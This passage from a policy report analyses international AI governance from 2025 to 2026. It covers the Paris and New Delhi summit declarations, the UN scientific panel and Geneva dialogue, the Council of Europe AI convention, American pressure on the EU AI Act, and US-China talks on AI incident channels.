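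Officials had largely settled the declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU members began voting on it in writing on 5 February and had all approved it, as a non-binding instrument, by the evening of 6 February. The Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that it circulated the text again a day later with only "a minor update in the title". The summit opened on 10 February, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, so his officials had very little time to negotiate the wording.

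The signatories wanted AI to be accessible, open, inclusive and sustainable. They launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study its effects on work. The text leaves out the risk thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. It refers to them only indirectly, in a passage that commends the earlier summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". A note at the top, which Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces, restricts the text to civil uses of AI, following the approach of previous summits.

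The copy of the Paris summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 signatories. By either count, far more governments signed than at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration for nearly opposite reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to CSIS. Vice President Vance's speech at the summit fits that account. Britain wanted the declaration to do more. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that a British government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't properly address harder questions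 about national security. The government agreed with much of the text, signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, and denied that it was following Washington.

France could not easily have redrafted the text to satisfy both Britain and the United States. Adding detail about global governance to win over Britain would have made the text worse for the United States. Britain would have had even less of the clarity it said it wanted if France had removed the international bodies to win over the United States.

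Many people found Britain's explanation hard to believe. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the declaration. But others also thought the text was too weak. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the declaration was so vague, and that some European officials were considering asking for the summits to end.

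### New Delhi, February 2026

India wanted the fourth summit to spread the use of AI and showcase its own industry. It opened the event to the public, and 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. China was nearly absent because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, but it still endorsed the declaration.

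On Friday 20 February, India's technology minister expected at least 70 endorsers, according to Perrigo's *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026). The declaration came out late the next day with 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, which IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three days later. Later accounts use this figure. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so more than a quarter of them hadn't endorsed the text when it came out.

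Three governments could join within days of publication because joining required little of them. In the full text, printed in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognise" voluntary projects, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy systems.

The companies' pledges had changed too. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two pledges: to publish anonymised statistics about how people use their systems, so that others can study the effects on jobs and the economy, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves poorly. Perrigo points out that these pledges made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk. The second has some safety value, because a test in an under-represented language can reveal dangers that an English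 one misses. But neither pledge would stop a company from releasing a model, though the Seoul pledge in principle could.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and national security risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all.

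### Why Washington changed its answer

The same American administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one, and it did not become any fonder of global governance in between. Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit "We totally reject global governance of AI" on the Friday, one day before India published the declaration with the United States among its endorsers. The two texts differ in these ways:

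| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No use of the word, though countries should have "ownership of their transition strategies" | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
| Voluntariness | "Voluntary" once, about earlier summits' pledges | "Voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times |
| Inclusion | "Inclusive" in the title, with human rights, gender equality and linguistic diversity | Affordable access for "all sections of society", but no mention of human rights, gender or diversity |
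| Sustainability | A main priority, "for people and the planet" | Energy-efficient systems, partly as a way to make AI affordable |
| International bodies | Names the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the G7 and others, and supports a UN panel and dialogue | Names no existing body |

Of the three plausible explanations for the American change, the wording of the texts is the most obvious. The New Delhi declaration omits or softens everything the Americans reportedly disliked in the Paris one. India kept the idea of inclusion but expressed it as access and affordability, which also suits a government that wants to sell AI abroad. Brookings concludes that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies.

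American officials may have responded differently to the two texts because of what each would lead to. The New Delhi text's voluntary status can't fully explain the difference, because the Paris text was non-binding too. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and both existed within the year. If American officials worried that vague promises turn into institutions, these UN plans gave them a specific reason for concern. The projects in the New Delhi text would mostly give countries tools, research links and training.

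The second explanation is that India was the host. The United States had good reasons to please India, which joined the American-led Pax Silica group on the sidelines of the summit. Nolan describes this as a sign of warming relations after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil. Refusing India's declaration in the same week would have been awkward. France, by contrast, belongs to the EU, whose regulations Vance had come to Paris to attack. But India co-chaired the Paris summit, and that did not win American support for the Paris text. Nor did having France as host always prevent agreement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that G7 leaders adopted nine declarations when France chaired their summit in June 2026.

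The third explanation is timing. One version is that the administration softened during its first year, though there is little sign of this in what its officials said about global governance. The other is that the new officials had no time to influence a finished text in February 2025, while a year later everyone knew what they objected to. This second version is more convincing, but it still depends on the wording, since more time would have helped only if somebody used it to change the text.

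The wording therefore seems the best explanation, with India's importance as a partner making it easier for the United States to sign. This judgement rests on only two cases, and the text, host and date all differed between them, so it could easily be wrong. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If that summit's text gives the UN a role and the United States signs it, this explanation will look much weaker.

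Britain's behaviour is harder to explain by its stated reasons. It refused the Paris text for having too little on global governance and national security, then endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on global governance and nothing on national security. Britain may have lowered its expectations or wanted good relations with India. It may also have followed the United States both times, despite its denial. Its two decisions match Washington's, although two matches aren't much evidence.

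The summit declarations show little common ground between the United States and China. Both countries signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which mentions risk thresholds or new UN bodies. China didn't sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which included shared risk thresholds, and the United States didn't sign the Paris statement, which supported new UN bodies. The American position depends on who is president, however. Under Biden, the United States signed the Seoul Declaration, which describes work at the UN favorably.

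### Resolutions and a scientific panel

The General Assembly had begun with agreement, adopting by consensus in March 2024 an American-led resolution called "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development". A few months later it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) lists joint support for UN resolutions among the signs of progress between the two countries after Bletchley. Each country had centred its resolution on its own priority and allowed the other's to pass, which was easy to do because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding.

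In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, governments committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government or company, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. States give up very little sovereignty to the panel, since it can't inspect anything or tell a government what to do. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

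The United States still voted against the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. The endorsement in New Delhi came later that month. The United States had led the first AI resolution two years earlier, under a different president, but was now willing to be almost alone in opposing a list of scientists. The panel's cost can hardly explain this. A principled refusal to let the UN have a role, or a fear of what the panel might become, is a better explanation.

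The vote also shows that a firm position can achieve little in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The United States could refuse to join the majority, but it couldn't block the panel's creation or stop it from publishing, as it could have in a negotiation that required everyone's consent.

### The Geneva dialogue

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN members together with companies, academics and campaigners. In practice, delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

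The United States took part at working level, sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Sending an adviser let Washington put its view on the record without treating the forum as a place where it might reach an agreement. The EU's representative asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

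Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they aren't a representative sample, but the gap between governments and the other groups is still informative.

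Most governments have no frontier company to regulate. Rules about testing frontier models would mainly bind firms in the United States and China, while capacity-building would bring these governments' countries money and training. According to the panel's report, the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds 15%. A government without a frontier company can care about safety and still use its limited influence to ask for computing power first.

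This suggests that advocates of safety rules could offer a trade that combines safety testing with training and equipment for poorer countries. Such a proposal would give most governments something they rank highly, while they might be less interested in safety on its own. China already makes capacity-building a large part of its offer, and the United States promotes adoption of its own technology, so developing countries can look elsewhere for help without safety conditions.

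The co-chairs in Geneva, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their own summary of the discussion instead of a negotiated declaration, so no government had to refuse one. The meeting's main idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes as a way to connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states. Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports.

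These are modest technical measures, but any incident channel would need some of them. Chatham House acknowledges that the process can't bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among the other countries. The process also may not last. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the panel has a three-year remit, while the dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

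### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Meanwhile, both powers have been recruiting partners for their own groups. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and the EU, joined after a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Membership can bring practical benefits. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned pilot in Panama's ports that would speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by tracking their origin.

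Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. By the end of China's annual AI conference in July 2026, 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Its tentative headquarters is in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation.

The totals, 24 and 29, are not directly comparable. Pax Silica's members signed a political declaration about supply chains, while China's partners agreed to set up a new international organisation. Neither total measures how many governments would take one side's advice about the safety of a frontier model. So far, both groups mainly offer members a share in the benefits of AI, and a member that wants chips or training has little reason to ask for limits on the models.

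At the Pax Silica summit in June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. This helps test the explanation for New Delhi, because an administration that objected to multilateral texts in general wouldn't have organised one. It seems willing to sign them when it likes the contents and they give the UN no role.

### Firm or problem-solving?

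Almost none of the drafting is public, so any classification of these episodes is an interpretation. The sources don't use these labels; the table assigns them using the signs set out earlier.

| Episode | Reading | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Britain as host, Bletchley | Mostly problem-solving | Wrote a mild text that rivals could sign and put testing in a separate one for a smaller group |
| China, Seoul ministerial | Unclear | Took part but didn't sign, with no public demand or refusal |
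| The hosts and companies, Seoul | Problem-solving | Moved the promise from states to firms, so that a Chinese firm could join |
| United States, Paris | Firm | Refused openly, objected to whole themes and made no public counter-offer |
| Britain, Paris | Closer to firm | Refused openly, but gave reasons and signed narrower agreements |
| India and the United States, New Delhi | Scope narrowing, by agreement or under pressure | Contested subjects are missing, and both major powers endorsed the result |
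| United States and China, 2024 resolutions | Mild problem-solving | Each supported a text built around the other's priority |
| United States, UN panel and dialogue | Firm | Voted against the panel, then sent an adviser to the dialogue |
| Other governments, Geneva | Exploratory | Exchanged priorities without bargaining over a text |
| Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation | Coalition-building | Each power chose its own subject and offered benefits to those who joined |

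Firm refusals did not stop a text or an institution in any of these cases. The Paris declaration went ahead with about 60 signatures, and the General Assembly appointed its panel. When negotiators wanted every major power to sign, they narrowed the scope of the text, and safety was the subject they cut most. American pressure can't explain all of this, because France had moved the summits towards investment before Trump took office, and India had its own reasons to talk about access rather than risk.

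New Delhi is the best candidate for a case where refusing to sign won a state better terms, since the United States refused the Paris text and a year later got one that fitted its objections closely. An early Indian draft would help to show whether the refusal made the difference. If the draft named the UN and the final version didn't, the refusal probably won the United States a concession. If India left the UN out from the start, the United States may simply have been offered a text it liked.

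## Binding rules in Europe

The first binding international treaty on AI is easier to study than the New Delhi declaration because its negotiators published four drafts.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, finished the text of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in March 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty applies to AI in general, not just frontier models, and is mainly about people's rights rather than catastrophic accidents. But its negotiators faced a problem that anyone negotiating over frontier AI will also face: private companies build the most capable systems, and governments don't want outsiders looking at what their security agencies do with them.

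### Influence without a vote

Only the Council of Europe's members could vote on the text, while the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers. Yet *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) concludes that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU's members, dominated the talks. This account draws on seven interviews, including one with a Commission official and two with members of the negotiating committee's bureau.

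The Americans had influence mainly because the Europeans wanted their signature. The committee that prepared the talks had recommended a text that states outside Europe could join, and Germany, France and several other EU governments cared more about wide participation than about ambitious rules. They gave up little, since the EU's own AI Act would bind their companies anyway. Money may also have mattered. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023) cites an anonymous source who said the organisation hoped Washington would pay to promote the treaty, as it did for an earlier one on cybercrime, but one person's view of other people's motives is weak evidence.

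The United States also influenced who could attend the negotiations. It asked for the drafting to take place in closed meetings of potential signatories, and the other governments agreed, which excluded campaigners and companies but not the American delegation. *The CoE Convention on AI*, by CAIDP, a civil society group that works on AI policy, complains that non-member states could therefore attend drafting sessions that civil society could not. Officials told Hoxtell that leaks had been complicating the talks and that governments spoke more candidly in private. The Commission had at first wanted an open process, but it gave way after some EU governments sided with the United States and Britain.

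Campaigners could still comment at the full meetings, though they had little time to study each draft. They won a few changes, including a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

It is hard to attribute a particular clause to a particular state. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares the published drafts in detail. She also asked the committee's secretariat for governments' positions and was told they were not public. The drafts show when the text changed, but the only sources on why it changed are interviews and leaks.

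### The dispute over private companies

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover companies. The EU wanted companies covered by default, with each state allowed to opt out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, with each state free to opt in to wider coverage. Britain, Canada and Japan supported the American position. According to the American law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the dispute brought the talks to a stalemate in January 2024, when the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel threatened not to sign.

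The text changed in this order:

| Text | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| First drafts, June 2022 and early 2023 | Covered, "regardless of whether" an activity is public or private |
| American proposal, reported in June 2023 | Outside the treaty unless a state declares otherwise |
| Working draft, July 2023 | No longer regulated directly |
| Final text, 2024 | Each state must address the risks companies create, but chooses how |

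The EU's preferred wording disappeared within weeks of the American proposal, which suggests that the proposal, or the threat behind it, caused the change. The July draft also dropped several specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova shows that the first draft's categories of significant and unacceptable risk had been removed even earlier, and nobody outside the talks knows exactly why.

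Hoxtell is mostly right to describe the final text as a victory for the opt-in approach, but the EU also gained something. Under the American proposal, a state that did not opt in would have had no duties concerning private companies. Under the final text, every party "shall address risks and impacts" from companies' use of AI, and it must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by "other appropriate measures". The official explanatory report weakens this duty considerably because, as Stoyanova points out, it allows voluntary measures and says that new legislation isn't necessarily required. A government could presumably cite company pledges like those made in Seoul as evidence of compliance.

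The wording also solved a political problem for the Biden administration. A state that dislikes part of a treaty normally has to announce that it is opting out, and the administration did not want to openly exempt American companies from a human rights treaty. The final text let it sign without doing so.

On this evidence, the United States refused to compromise on direct duties for companies and threatened to leave, but it also worked toward a solution. It explained its difficulty, offered a draft, and accepted a general duty that its own proposal had left out. The Commission accepted wording that met its stated need to make clear that companies have responsibilities too.

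### The national-security carve-out

The two sides swapped positions on national security. Hoxtell's interviewees say that American officials wanted the treaty to cover security agencies' use of AI, and that the EU insisted on excluding it. The Americans reasoned that any government might one day apply to join, and that covering national security would force states that disregard human rights, such as China, to accept real limits or stay out. The American officials also worried that an exemption would set a norm that let any government excuse an abuse by calling it security.

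The Commission could not agree, because EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility and had given the Commission no mandate to negotiate about it in the treaty. The governments had just had the same argument over the AI Act, which in the end exempted military, defence and national-security uses. The Americans accepted that the EU would not change its position.

This account of the American position warrants some caution because it comes from interviews held in 2025, after the talks had failed to produce what the interviewees say Washington wanted. If American officials knew that the Commission had no mandate, asking for coverage carried no risk for them. Still, their reasons fit the Biden administration's wider aim of using the treaty to separate democracies from China.

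The treaty text, published in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), says that a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. A second clause excludes national defence entirely. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the first clause a "blanket exemption", but it is slightly narrower than that, because it permits a state to apply the treaty to its security agencies and records an understanding that their work will respect international human rights law. Campaigners fought for that understanding, but it adds no new duty because states already owe those obligations under other treaties.

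In both disputes, the side that could say it lacked the authority to concede got its way, as Putnam's account of two-level games would predict. American negotiators had no law from Congress letting them regulate private AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. The Commission lacked a mandate from its member governments.

Another explanation is that both of these parties were asking for a narrower treaty. When negotiators want as many signatures as possible, a party that wants to leave something out starts with an advantage, whether or not anyone is constrained. A dispute in which the constrained side wanted more in the treaty would separate the two explanations, but there was no such dispute in these talks.

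### How much each party can decide for itself

Several other articles let each government choose how to comply. Each party must carry out the treaty's principles "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". The treaty bars nearly all reservations, which are statements by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty. But the declaration about private companies has much the same effect as a reservation, and a party can amend it at any time.

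Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disagreements about what the treaty means by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Because there are no international inspections and a party can leave with a few months' notice, states give up little sovereignty for a legally binding commitment.

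The treaty does not generally apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore largely excludes the training phase, during which a frontier model could escape its developer's control. Campaigners had asked for clear duties at the design stage, but governments resisted because they feared slowing innovation. For systems the treaty does cover, parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether some uses need a ban.

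### Signatures and ratifications

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, counting the EU as one. They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China, India and Russia were not at the talks and have not signed. Only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

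Signing the treaty signals an intention to join, but its duties apply only to parties that have ratified it, and only once it is in force. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. Its 27 countries have not signed separately, so unless more members sign, the three must come from the 15 that have, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and San Marino. The treaty takes effect between three and four months after the required ratifications are in place.

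The three declarations filed so far show how much discretion the compromise allows. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Norway says it will also apply them to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any. The United States has not filed a declaration and doesn't have to until it ratifies the treaty.

### Did the compromise save the treaty?

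Defenders of the compromise can say that without it there might have been no treaty with any reach beyond Europe. Five governments had threatened to stay out, and all five signed. The broad wording may also last longer, since nobody has to renegotiate it whenever the technology changes. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention works in a similar way and is still useful more than twenty years later. Hoxtell adds that judges can use the principles to interpret existing human rights law, and that countries with no AI rules of their own can use them as a starting point.

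Another argument for the compromise is that the strict duties for companies that negotiators gave up would have had little effect. EU countries would have had the AI Act either way, so the duties would mostly have changed things in countries outside the EU, and the largest of those were the ones refusing to sign.

Critics say the treaty now fails to cover the most important uses of AI. Karine Caunes of CAIDP said the text did not fully cover the systems with the greatest impact, "those that are deployed in the private sector". The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) welcomed the draft but said it had always wanted the treaty to cover companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that PACE also urged members to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it. AlgorithmWatch warned that leaving companies out would send a dangerous signal.

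Events since 2024 favour the critics, though for a reason that neither side stressed at the time. The Europeans weakened the text largely to gain American participation, but they have gained only a signature. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify, and Trump has rescinded the executive order on which the American negotiators based their position. The weaker wording will remain unless every party accepts an amendment.

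A stricter treaty might not have done better, since it could have drawn fewer signatures and still only one ratification. But the only party to ratify so far is one whose own law already went further, so the treaty has probably changed very little. The best evidence for the treaty's defenders would be several ratifications by countries without AI laws, especially if they chose Norway's option over Ukraine's.

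### American pressure on the AI Act

The EU could accept a weak treaty because it had the AI Act. The United States could weaken a treaty by threatening not to sign it, but the EU doesn't need American approval for its own legislation, so Washington could only make the law harder for the EU to keep.

The part of the Act that matters most for frontier AI covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Their developers must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Companies that breach these rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

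These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that explains how to meet them. In April 2025, while the experts were still drafting the code, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it. The experts published the code that July, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

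The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has to obey the AI Act and must find its own way to prove that it does. Refusing therefore leaves the company with the same duties and less certainty about what will satisfy them, which probably explains why most of the leading developers signed despite the US government's objections. At the summits, by contrast, a government that rejected a text had no duties under it.

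The tariff threats covered digital taxes and regulation in general. In February 2025, the same month as Vance's attack on European digital rules in Paris, Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose taxes and regulations burdened American technology companies. In August the US and the EU published a trade framework that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15% and promised to address unjustified barriers to digital trade. Within days Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limit chip exports to countries that kept digital taxes and digital market rules. The Commission replied that the EU and its members had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their own territory. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went to Brussels and linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

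Lutnick's offer was issue linkage. It named something the United States would give in return, so the American stance was not firm. The EU's stated position was firmer, since it refused in principle to trade its right to legislate. But most American complaints were about digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms and large technology companies. The AI Act was a secondary target, so it is risky to read every later change in the Act as a response to tariffs.

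### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and the EU adopted them in 2026. They mainly changed the dates for "high-risk" AI, the law's term for systems used in sensitive decisions or built into certain regulated products.

| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
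| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | No change |

If American pressure had been the main cause of the delay, it should have affected the duties in the last row. The letter of April 2025 was about the code for general-purpose models, and American companies build most of the models subject to those duties. Yet the duties stayed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The rules that were delayed also burden European manufacturers, banks and employers.

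In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, said the high-risk rules should be delayed. These requests fit the outcome better than American pressure does, though not perfectly, because the companies didn't get a pause on the rules for general-purpose models.

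A more mundane explanation is that the Commission delayed the rules that companies had no agreed way of meeting and kept those for which a method existed. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, but the European standards bodies were far behind schedule. Providers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow.

The late standards gave the Commission a reason to delay, and European lobbying made the delay politically attractive. American pressure may have contributed to the decision. The Commission ruled out any pause in July and proposed one in November, but Trump's threats and further European complaints both came in between, so the timing doesn't show which had an effect. But Lutnick was still asking for changes to the digital rules five days after the Commission published the Omnibus, so the proposal evidently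 hadn't satisfied Washington. Open threats may even have protected the rules for general-purpose models, since weakening them would have looked like giving in, although nobody has produced direct evidence of that.

Washington could influence enforcement as well as the dates. The Commission decides which developers to investigate and how much to fine them, so it can treat an American company leniently without any change to the Act. A series of lenient decisions about American models, alongside strict ones about Mistral's, would be better evidence of successful pressure than anything in the Omnibus.

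## The talks between the United States and China

Trading advanced American chips for Chinese safety commitments has played no visible part in what the United States and China have agreed so far, although the United States offered Brussels a similar trade of lower steel tariffs for changes to its digital rules. The American and Chinese presidents have instead settled on narrow subjects that don't involve chips. They chose human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 and, in 2026, a line for warning each other about AI accidents, which was still not working in mid-November.

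### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The Los Angeles Times calls these the two countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. The two sides authorised further talks for the following year. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals, almost three years before China agreed to set up an incident channel.

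Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. American participants recall that the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to export controls. Chinese state radio reported an in-depth, professional and constructive exchange about technological risks and global governance, and said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to a summary in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Радио Китай*, 2024). Both accounts include the complaint about restrictions, but they differ on whether the rest of the meeting was useful, and each comes from a side that cared how the meeting looked.

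The two delegations may also have been thinking about different technologies. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that Americans see a single race to artificial general intelligence, while the Chinese see several races to apply AI in manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, thinks this difference made loss of control seem abstract to Chinese officials. If only American companies were trying to build a system that might escape its makers' control, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans should deal with it. Daniel Remler, who was in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested in the risk. Even a delegation that was worried about loss of control had a reason to hide its concern if it expected the United States to propose limits on Chinese models next.

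### The nuclear statement

Six months later, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Los Angeles Times describes a wider promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors that detect a launch and the networks that carry orders. Under the narrower promise, a military could still use AI to sort radar signals, warn the president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a human decided whether to launch.

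The subject suited both governments much better than runaway AI had. According to Brookings, both presidents favoured human control before their officials discussed a statement. The promise did not favour the country with the better models, whereas a limit on frontier development would have either slowed the leader or held back the country behind it. It also required them to give up almost no sovereignty, since neither government had to admit an inspector, report an accident, put a duty on a company or agree on a definition of dangerous AI. Because the statement did not cover civilian AI, Chinese officials had little reason to respond by complaining about chips.

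Other things had also changed between the Geneva and Lima meetings. Officials met in Geneva, but presidents met in Lima, and a president can approve wording on the spot that a delegation would have to refer home. Trump had won the election less than two weeks before the Lima meeting, so Biden was about to leave office and had a strong reason to accept whatever agreement he could get. Nuclear weapons were also a difficult subject, since China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

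The narrow subject probably mattered most, because even a more senior delegation in Geneva would have been asking China to discuss limits that it regarded as a trap, but two meetings are too few to be sure. The drawback of choosing an easy subject is that the statement doesn't require either government to show the other how its nuclear systems work, so neither can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

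### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The dialogue lapsed when Trump returned to office in 2025. It resumed because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from public release in the spring of 2026 to stop hackers from exploiting it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the two governments were again quietly discussing an emergency channel. One senior American official said that its form and level of formality were still undecided.

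The change was abrupt. Aalok Mehta of CSIS still said that week that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China about governing AI. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

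The two governments described the result of the summit differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that the presidents had agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Bessent's word suggests a procedure with a specific purpose, which is more than the commitment to talk that Guo described. The written American account, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), begins with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that Chinese officials have used since.

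Chinese state radio had already called the Geneva meeting the first session of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, so the dialogue that the presidents launched in May 2026 was not really new. In September they announced that they had established it.

### The Washington summit

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng did most of the preparation for Xi's visit to Washington in September. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security.

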